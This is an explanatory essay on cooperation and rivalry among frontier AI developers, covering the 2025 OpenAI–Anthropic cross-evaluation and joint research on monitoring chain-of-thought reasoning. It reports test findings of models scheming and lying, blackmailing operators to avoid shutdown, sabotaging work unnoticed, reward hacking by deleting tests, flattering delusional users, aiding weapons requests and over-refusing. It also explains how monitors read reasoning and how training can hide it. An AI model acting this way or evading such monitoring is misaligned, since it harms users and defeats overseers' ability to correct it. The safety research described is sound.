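# Cooperation and restraint among rival frontier AI developers

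## The claim that AI developers are at war with one another, and how to test it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable in existence. They compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and prestige, and the heads of several have warned that their technology could do catastrophic harm. Some observers liken this rivalry to the "war of every man, against every man" described by the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which there is no authority above the contestants and nobody can safely hold back. Yet the same companies have tested one another's models, shared research and kept some products off the market. Whether these episodes count against the comparison depends on what Hobbes claimed, which is more complicated than the famous phrase suggests.

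Three American companies led the field in late 2026. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) had long been in a second tier, but Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that both were closing the gap. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the best American ones in December. *The Warring States Period*, a forum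 post that compares the companies to the rival kingdoms of ancient China, puts the number of laboratories working at full scale worldwide at ten.

### What Hobbes claimed

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes how people live when there is no common power over them, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. He starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has about the same hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

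Hobbes derives three causes of quarrel from this. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, which then meant distrust, makes them attack for safety. Since anyone may strike, he argues, it is reasonable to strike early and keep gathering power until nobody else could be a danger. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Diffidence, or distrust of others, is the main cause of war in Hobbes's argument. He grants that some people would gladly live "within modest bounds". But others enjoy conquest for its own sake, and a person who only defends will not survive long among people who expand, so the moderate have to expand too. The argument doesn't require anyone to be wicked, and Hobbes says explicitly that he is not accusing human nature.

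Hobbes writes that war lies "not in actual fighting, but in the known disposition thereto", for as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary". He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency over many days and not a shower or two. A quiet year between two AI companies is therefore no evidence of peace if each still expects the other to take any advantage it can. Prosperity is no evidence either, since the kings in Hobbes's example face one another like gladiators, with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, while their subjects' industry carries on. A test of the claim should look for assurance, meaning some reason for a developer to believe that its rivals will not exploit its restraint.

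### Why people apply the picture to AI companies

The AI industry fits Hobbes's starting point fairly well. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of each other in capability. The three causes of quarrel are also easy to find. For competition, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to multi-billion-dollar valuations, ever-growing pay packages and the incentive to take market share. For glory, two chief executives have quarreled. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff, while Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest".

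Diffidence is the cause that worries people most. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among American AI leaders that progress might soon call for a slowdown, but also a belief that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hobbes's moderate person, who is forced to expand, is in much the same position.

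The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a Hobbesian war among AI developers without naming Hobbes. He compares the leading American companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting for a new market while a notional regulator looks on helplessly. His comparison rests on the absence of an authority over the companies. He lists nine constraints on the AI race, including data, chips, electricity, capital and public anger, and says that US regulation is not one of them. The federal centre that tests AI models had a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher can earn at a top laboratory, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI.

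In You on AI's imagined debate *Thomas Hobbes vs Andy Clark on AI*, Hobbes responds to a proposal for many partial powers that keep one another in check. He says such a network falls back into the state of nature as soon as two members disagree about something vital and nobody stands above them to settle it. The debate is fiction and proves nothing about the companies, but any agreement among AI developers has to meet this objection.

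People inside the industry have begun to ask for something like Hobbes's remedy, a power set over all of them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic because, in his view, it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. These appeals suggest that the companies distrust one another, since they would otherwise have less need of an outside power, but companies bent on conquest would be unlikely to ask for one. Hobbes thought that fear of death inclines people to peace and that reason suggests the terms.

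### Alliances and law

Two features of the real situation make the comparison hard to test.

In Hobbes's state of nature, people often band together, for defence and for plunder. The weak can kill the strong, he says, "by confederacy with others, that are in the same danger", and a farmer with good land should expect neighbours to arrive "with forces united" to take it. So when American developers join forces against companies that copy their models, they do what Hobbes would have predicted. An alliance is better evidence against him if it outlives the common threat, or if it binds its members in their dealings with each other.

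The other complication is that AI companies are subject to courts, contracts, and statutes against theft and fraud. The claim that American developers live in a state of nature is therefore literally false, and Ferguson's analogy is weakest here because Mafia families could not sue each other. But the law also means that a company may behave well more because of legal risk than because it trusts its rivals. Hobbes notes that a man locks his doors and chests even though he knows that there are laws and armed officers to avenge him, and that the locks show what he thinks of his neighbours and servants. Similarly, an AI company that guards its research against rivals shows that it distrusts them, but not that it is at war with them.

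The remaining claim is narrower. It concerns matters that the law leaves largely open, such as how fast to build, how much to test and what to release, as well as dealings across borders, where American and Chinese developers answer to different governments. Croucher makes this point about cyberattacks in *The Internet Is Hobbes’s Nightmare, Now With AI*, writing that countries have laws but the internet has "no common sheriff" above them.

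Antitrust law can also hinder cooperation. To protect customers, who usually gain when companies compete, it forbids agreements among competitors that restrict competition, for instance by fixing prices or limiting output. An agreement to build AI more slowly, or to hold back a product until everyone has tested theirs, could look like a limit on output. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four developers over their public support for a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about these rules discourages joint safety work by laboratories. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the industry's request for an exemption as a ruse. Whoever is right, a failure to cooperate does not by itself show that developers are hostile to one another.

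### Five conditions for cooperation

Hobbes explains why restraint is dangerous but says little in this chapter about when it might be safe enough to try. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, takes up that question for AI companies. It begins with a race in which coming first is worth more than coming second. One company spends less on safety to move faster. Its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut their safety spending too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with more dangerous products.

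The paper presents this as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast. The scenario requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and the paper notes that latecomers in many industries do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The scenario also gets worse when the front-runners are close together, since a small cut in safety can then change who leads. The model is consistent with Hobbes's argument from equality on this point.

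To "cooperate", in their usage, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, on the understanding that others will do likewise. To "defect" is to fall below it. Companies that cooperate in this sense can go on competing over everything else. Whether cooperation makes sense for one of them depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the rival will cooperate
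- *a*, the payoff if both cooperate
- *b*, the payoff from cooperating while the rival defects
- *c*, the payoff from defecting while the rival cooperates
- *d*, the payoff if both defect

A company does better to cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Each of the five conditions moves one of these quantities in the right direction.

| Condition | Definition | Effect |
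|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is confident that others will cooperate | raises *p* |
| Shared upside | It expects to gain a lot if everyone cooperates | raises *a* |
| Low exposure | It expects to lose little if it cooperates and others do not | raises *b* |
| Low advantage | It expects to gain little by exploiting the cooperation of others | lowers *c* |
| Shared downside | It expects to do badly if everyone defects | lowers *d* |

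An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. Suppose two companies each decide whether to finish their safety tests before a release. If both finish, each gets 3; if both skip the tests, each gets 1. If only one finishes, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. When a company believes its rival will finish with probability *p*, the expected value of testing is 3*p* and that of skipping is 3*p* + 1. Skipping is better at every value of *p*, so greater trust in the rival doesn't make testing the better choice. Now suppose that customers avoid untested products, so a company that skips alone gets 2 instead of 4. Testing becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. If the company that tests alone also keeps some loyal customers, and gets 0.5 instead of 0, testing is better once *p* exceeds one third.

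Promises of good faith achieve little while the rewards for breaking them stay high, but a modest reduction in those rewards can make a modest amount of trust sufficient. Askell and colleagues add that a single-round model makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can build trust or retaliate. They also concede that their model is too simple, since cooperation comes in degrees and a company may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept its word.

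### Four questions and three grades of evidence

Hobbes and the five conditions together suggest four questions to put to any episode in which rival developers appear to cooperate or hold back.

The first question about an act of restraint is what the developer gave up, which might be revenue, time, a technical lead or nothing at all. The second is whether a rival could exploit it, which separates a risk from an ordinary business expense. The third is who verified it. A company's own word gives its rivals little assurance, but an inspection by an outsider, or by the rivals themselves, may give them a good deal. The fourth is whether it lasted. A commitment that a company drops as soon as a competitor pulls ahead is only a lull in what Hobbes would call war.

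The answers divide the evidence into three grades, of which statements are the weakest. A chief executive might tell a conference that the whole industry should slow down, while their own company changes nothing. The speech may make an agreement easier to reach, but it exposes the company to very little risk.

Cooperation that benefits each party immediately is stronger evidence against the claim, since the parties have to do something. For example, two developers might swap lists of stolen credit cards that fraudsters use to open accounts. Each would block more fraud within a day, without having to rely on the other's goodwill next month. But Hobbes's confederates could also have cooperated in this way, so it doesn't rule out a state of war.

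Costly restraint means giving up revenue, time or a technical lead when a rival could take advantage of it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, finds that it gives useful advice on making poisons, and holds it back until June to fix the fault. In April a competitor releases a similar model and takes some of the developer's customers. If no law required the delay, the developer has done what Hobbes's argument from diffidence says a prudent party cannot safely do. Its motives can still be in doubt. When Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the company presented this as a precaution, but Ferguson saw it as a threat to its rivals. Outsiders can more easily establish what a developer gave up, what opening it left to competitors and how long the restraint lasted than why it acted.

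## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August both published the results. Developers had rarely tested a rival's model with the rival's consent, and OpenAI (2025) called this the first major cross-lab evaluation. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies hoped to find problems their own tests may have missed. A developer tends to test for failures it already expects, and a competitor with different worries may test for others.

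OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both Claude models are reasoning models, as are o3 and o4-mini. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, although testers can switch this off in the Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reply directly.

### Access and exposure

OpenAI accessed Claude through a public API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send prompts to a model and receive its replies. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. With every filter in place, a tester might learn only that the filters work, not what the model would do without them.

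An API does not reveal a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data, or anything its developer has not released. OpenAI could still read the reasoning that Claude wrote before answering, and it published extracts. Anthropic usually tests models partly by writing the opening words of their replies, but OpenAI did not let outside users do this.

The companies gave each other little that could be used against them. Any paying customer could already question these models, so if Anthropic had used the tests against OpenAI, it would have learned only somewhat more about them than a customer could. This was low exposure, in the terms of Askell and colleagues' model. The larger risk was to reputation. The companies told VentureBeat that the results would help businesses choose between models, so each was letting its closest competitor help advise its customers on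 what to buy. But OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the reports came out, so the worst findings concerned models that both companies had already improved on.

### Following instructions and resisting manipulation

OpenAI first tested how well the models follow what it calls the instruction hierarchy, which puts built-in rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's requests. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the model's standing instructions (its system prompt) and tried repeatedly to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In one failure, Opus 4 identified the request as a trick and refused to reveal the password, but printed it while explaining the refusal.

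Another test used long conversations in which a user tries to talk the model out of its standing instructions. Both Claude models did better than o3. This was partly to be expected, since OpenAI's testers had found these conversations by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and then replayed them to Claude word for word. Some of the recorded failures were good behaviour. In one conversation, the model was instructed to speak only in verse, and the user then described a friend having what seemed to be a severe allergic reaction. Every model gave medical advice in plain prose, which OpenAI regarded as the right response even though it was scored as disobedience.

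A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models in about 20 disguised forms each, for roughly 1,200 prompts in all. An automated grader gave every reply a badness score, and OpenAI averaged 1 − badness over the most harmful tenth of the attempts. This is a severe measure, since a model that refuses 90 out of 100 prompts and complies fully with the other 10 scores zero, even though its average over all the prompts is 0.9.

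The four reasoning models did well, though each failed at least a few times, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the replies and concluded that most of this gap came from grading mistakes. In one prompt, a landlord wanted to keep families and disabled people out of his flats without appearing to discriminate. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the grader marked as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told him to apply them to everyone, which the grader marked as a failure. The Claude models redirected requests in this way more often, so the errors lowered their scores more. OpenAI reported the errors even though the raw scores favoured its own models.

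In a gentler test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer, while the user offered various reasons for an exception. o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI's models also accept a separate developer message, which carries instructions from the business deploying the model. With the tutoring rules in that message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left these scores out of the comparison, which put its own models at some disadvantage.

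### Refusing to answer and answering wrongly

The largest difference between the two companies' models appeared in the tests of hallucination, the tendency of language models to confidently state false things. In one test, OpenAI asked for facts about real people, such as a birth date or a doctoral adviser, and counted the whole reply as a hallucination if any detail was wrong. Another test, SimpleQA, consisted of short factual questions with one correct answer each. The models could not search the web in either test. When they can, they get nearly all of these questions right.

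The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On the questions about people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often, and o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made many more errors. GPT-4o did best on those questions.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA questions about music show what the choice involves. Opus 4 refused 62% of them and got half of the rest right. Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the rest right. For every 100 questions, that gives approximately:

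| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 19 | 19 | 62 |
| Sonnet 4 | 5 | 14 | 81 |

Sonnet 4 made fewer errors than Opus 4, but only because it answered half as many questions. Its refusals were also poorly targeted. If it had refused the questions it was going to get wrong, most of its answers would have been right.

Whether a model should answer depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model with *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones then scores

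*R* − *k* × *W*

If *r* is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, *R* equals *r* × *W*, and the score becomes

*W* × (*r* − *k*)

Answering more questions at the same ratio raises the score when *r* is greater than *k* and lowers it when *r* is smaller, in which case the model would do better to refuse everything. On the music questions, *r* was 1 for Opus 4 and about one third for Sonnet 4. Opus 4's answers therefore raise its score if an error subtracts fewer points than a right answer adds, while Sonnet 4's do so only if an error subtracts less than about a third as many.

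OpenAI found that the ratio of right to wrong answers across SimpleQA as a whole was about the same for o3 as for the two Claude models, so their scores differ mainly because they attempted different numbers of questions. Suppose two models each get half their answers right, but one answers all 100 questions and the other only 30. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses half a point, the first model scores 25 and the second 7.5. If an error loses 2 points, they score −50 and −15. Someone settling a pub quiz might prefer the first model, while someone checking a drug dose might prefer the second. OpenAI held that a refusal is better than an error but did not say by how much, so its results do not establish which company made the better choice.

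Some refusals had little to do with uncertainty. Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where a well-known Indian YouTuber got married, citing privacy, while Opus 4 gave the correct answer. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay specific attention to refusals in future.

### Scheming

OpenAI used "scheming" to mean several kinds of deceptive behaviour, including lying, cheating on a task and deliberately underperforming to avoid a penalty. It had worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, to build 13 simulated workplaces in which a model's goals conflict. In one, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and later finds that the tool would produce a much better result. In another, it gets an impossible programming task. OpenAI checked whether the model misbehaved and whether it then lied about it.

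OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, calculated the share of runs with scheming, and averaged the shares over the 13 scenarios. All the models averaged below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 schemed more with its reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly. An average can mislead, since a model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 scores 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never or rarely schemed.

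OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. This is somewhat surprising, because it had developed nearly all the scenarios by probing its own smaller reasoning models for weaknesses, which should have made Claude look better.

In its written reasoning, o3 usually stated plainly that it was going to deceive, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words for lying even while preparing a misleading account. A developer that monitors reasoning for signs of deception would therefore catch o3 more easily. In some runs, models from both companies concluded that they were being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

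### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied less on fixed questions. According to its companion report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, it used AI agents built on Claude to play users and simulate situations, producing thousands of long conversations to test each kind of model behaviour. A separate investigator agent ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's staff also wrote some scenarios by hand that gave a model an opportunity and a motive to do harm.

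The companies' models differed most in cooperation with misuse, meaning help for a simulated user who openly wants to do something dangerous. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to give detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Opus 4 resisted more but sometimes complied, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* reported that a direct request was usually enough for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The instructions in these conversations encouraged the model to comply, and some outside filters were relaxed, so the results show what the model would do when its other protections fail rather than what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have received.

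Every model showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them even when they were wrong. The worst cases involved simulated users with delusions. Anthropic saw these most often in GPT-4.1 and its own Opus 4, which both tended to object at first and then give way. GPT-4.1 congratulated a user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication and believed that streetlights went out when they walked underneath. o3, which did well in most of Anthropic's tests, accepted a cancer patient's belief that their oncologist was poisoning them for a criminal conspiracy, and advised the patient on collecting evidence.

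Anthropic also tested for self-preservation and found that all the models would at least sometimes blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down, when the scenario gave them the means and a strong incentive. IBTimes UK gave the rates as 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini. The same figures appear in *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, a news report on Anthropic's separate study of 16 models in June 2025, where they come from an adapted version of the scenario. In that study's main comparison, according to Willison, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 80%. The low rates for o3 and o4-mini may reflect better training, but they can't be compared directly with Claude's because the scenario was different.

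When Anthropic tested sabotage, in which a model pursues a harmful aim without its overseers noticing, the Claude models succeeded most often. Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater general ability at long tasks. After Anthropic allowed for that ability, o4-mini stood out as relatively effective. In scenarios that revealed large-scale crime at the model's employer, every model occasionally reported the crime to outsiders on its own initiative, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the rest.

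o3 had the highest rate of needless refusals in Anthropic's tests, about 4% in extreme scenarios, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's hallucination tests the Claude models had been the ones that refused too much. The results are compatible, because a model can hesitate over obscure facts and still go along with a strange role-play, but a reader who had seen only one of the two reports would have come away with the wrong idea of which company's models were overcautious.

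Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects. None of the models seemed severely misaligned to Anthropic, which was "not acutely concerned" about any of them carrying out high-stakes sabotage or escaping control. It remained somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

### How far the results can be trusted

A rival has a stronger motive to find faults in a model than the company that made it, so its assessment is more informative than a self-assessment. But a rival also has a motive to exaggerate, and two companies testing each other at the same time are also tempted to go easy on each other. The published results show little sign of exaggeration or leniency. OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following the instruction hierarchy, and Anthropic ranked an OpenAI model above its own flagship.

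Some of this apparent generosity may reflect where each company had looked for faults. Developers write tests by looking for weaknesses in the models they know best, so a company's own models tend to do badly on them. OpenAI acknowledged this about its conversation tests and scheming scenarios. Anthropic's researchers likewise acknowledged, according to IBTimes UK, that they had built the blackmail scenarios around Claude's known tendencies. The gap between the GPT models and Claude on misuse is more striking because it runs against this bias.

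Unfamiliar interfaces were another source of error. Most of Anthropic's tests passed information to the models as plain text, in a format that differed from OpenAI's recommended practice and may have lowered the performance of o3 and o4-mini. This was still a problem in 2026, when OpenAI warned in guidance for outside evaluators that the choice of harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can make the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5's results on cybersecurity tests as an example.

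Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score most of the conversations, and acknowledged that this might introduce bias, since Claude was scoring rival models as well as itself. Both companies stressed that their scenarios were artificial and that the rates do not predict how often models misbehave in normal use. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and said it was not attempting an exact comparison.

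OpenAI learned less about its models' faults from the exercise than the headlines suggested. It said that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on, and that the good results for its reasoning models confirmed its internal findings. It saw some value in tests on subjects it would not have thought to cover, such as conversations about spirituality and gratitude. Outsiders gained a competitor's evidence about six widely used models, whereas before they had mostly had the developers' own.

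### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On 29 July 2025, between the tests and the publication of their results, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's API, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

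According to The Decoder, Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The comparisons covered programming, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's spokesperson defended this to the press as industry-standard benchmarking that also helped to improve safety.

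Anthropic said it would continue to provide the API "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which it too described as standard practice in the industry. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* differed slightly, reporting that Anthropic withdrew the special access OpenAI had received for the joint exercise. The testing was over by then, and both companies said the dispute was unrelated to it. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI using the exemption for safety tests afterwards.

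The exemption is hard to apply because Anthropic can't tell from OpenAI's questions how OpenAI will use the answers. When OpenAI asks Claude a thousand questions about self-harm, it learns how a careful competitor handles them, and it can use that to make ChatGPT safer, more attractive to buyers, or both. Anthropic has to rely on what OpenAI tells it or guess from the volume and pattern of use, so joint safety testing between companies with competing products requires some trust, even if the models are already public.

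The companies still published their results together four weeks after the quarrel. This is weak evidence that they could fight over commercial access and still keep an agreement about safety, which people in Hobbes's state of nature would struggle to do. Both companies had already finished the tests, and either would have looked bad if it had buried its results after a row, so they gave up almost nothing by keeping the agreement.

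### No second exercise

Neither company appears to have published another mutual evaluation by December 2026, and no third developer seems to have joined one. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, where its researchers list their work, had an entry for the 2025 exercise but none for a sequel.

Anthropic's researchers kept testing rivals' models, but without a reciprocal arrangement. In October 2025, they and their collaborators used more than 300,000 queries to test how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI weigh conflicting values. Each developer's models showed distinct priorities. The queries also exposed thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the developers' specifications for how their models should behave.

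*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) is a similar study of models acting on their own in high-stakes work. It presents four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The study added to the failures known from the earlier blackmail tests, but it required no restraint or disclosure from the companies whose models the team tested.

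New tools may have made a formal exchange seem less necessary. Anthropic released its 2025 test materials so that others could run similar checks without a deal between developers. In October 2025 it also published Petri, a free program in which AI agents put other models through simulated situations. A second version in January 2026 added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. These public tools let far more people look for faults, but they don't replace everything in the 2025 exercise, because an ordinary API user cannot ask a developer to relax its filters.

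OpenAI wrote in its 2025 report that independent bodies, such as the American and British government institutes that test AI models, were well placed to standardise this work. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their use of third-party evaluators (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*), although there were doubts about how mature the science was and how independent the evaluators were. In September, Claims Journal reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its main rivals, Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies hoped to launch a common standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

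## Joint research, open standards and common funds

In July 2025, researchers from five competing developers published a paper together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged the industry to keep models' reasoning readable to people, as much of it was in the reasoning models of the time. Of the 41 authors, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. Most of the others came from research organisations and the UK government's AI Security Institute. None worked at xAI or a Chinese developer.

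A company usually gives up little by taking part in joint research of this kind. But keeping a model's reasoning readable can make the model slower or more expensive to run, so a rival that stops doing it may gain an advantage.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before it replies. Suppose a company asks a model to fix a program until the program passes all its tests. The model might write that the fault is hard to find and that deleting the failing test would be easier, then delete the test and report that every test passes. A monitor, usually a second AI system that reads the reasoning, could catch this even if the final report looked fine. Korbak and colleagues cite misbehaving models that wrote phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

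Models write their reasoning down partly because they have to. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a word or part of a word. Results from the upper layers cannot return to the lower ones unless the model writes them down as text and reads them back. A transformer can therefore do a short calculation within its layers, but it needs the text as working memory for a long one, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Monitors can also use reasoning that models write down without needing to, but it is less dependable.

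Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Grading only the final answer puts no pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. But if the grader also sees the reasoning and penalises plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

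Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers devise standard tests of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning) and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports for new models. They also wanted developers to consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version if later training had made the reasoning harder to read. But they accepted that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large improvement in behaviour. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company to these recommendations.

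### What readable reasoning costs

Long chains of thought take time and computing power, and a developer can save both by training a model to write shorter ones. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of doing this. All three mostly preserved monitorability. Where it fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. A developer can apparently save some time and computing power this way without giving up much oversight.

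A change of architecture is more tempting. In a looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth, information goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that looped transformers had matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. At those rates, a developer that kept the standard design would need two to ten times as much computing power as a rival to get the same results. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, which gives developers another commercial reason to prefer it.

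Refusing to use such a technique would be costly restraint. In January 2026, the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of the leading developers, warned that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to read models' reasoning. It advised developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else equal, until other methods of looking inside models became as informative. This advice does not cover cases where the alternative costs half as much, since all else is then not equal.

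Restraint might come to require less sacrifice from developers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training models to make their reasoning more informative to a monitor. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had deteriorated and improved it in models whose reasoning had not. But the method optimises the reasoning directly, and OpenAI has aimed to avoid strong pressure of that kind for fear that models would learn to write misleading reasoning.

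### Anthropic and OpenAI train on the reasoning by accident

Both companies have exposed reasoning to graders that should not have seen it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a tiny fraction of Opus 4.6's training, near the end. The remaining incident, involving Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid exposing reasoning to graders.

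Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, guessed that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours of work. Building a fairly reliable check might have taken one person a couple of weeks. That little work would hardly have slowed Anthropic in a race, so competition is a poor explanation for the lapse, unless perhaps it made the company rush. Redwood pointed out that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not depend much on reading the models' reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

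Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then ran a new automatic detector over its past training and found that it had made the mistake too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and that the model's monitorability had stayed fairly constant, so it concluded that the error had probably done little harm.

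The reviewer mostly agreed but described how harm could have escaped these checks. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the episodes that this grader scores, and the grader marks it down only in those episodes. That is 15 episodes in every million, too few to show up in the averages. But a leading model is trained so extensively that even these few penalties might teach it to leave such thoughts out. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of dangerous goals at about 3%.

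### OpenAI's Astra is harder to monitor

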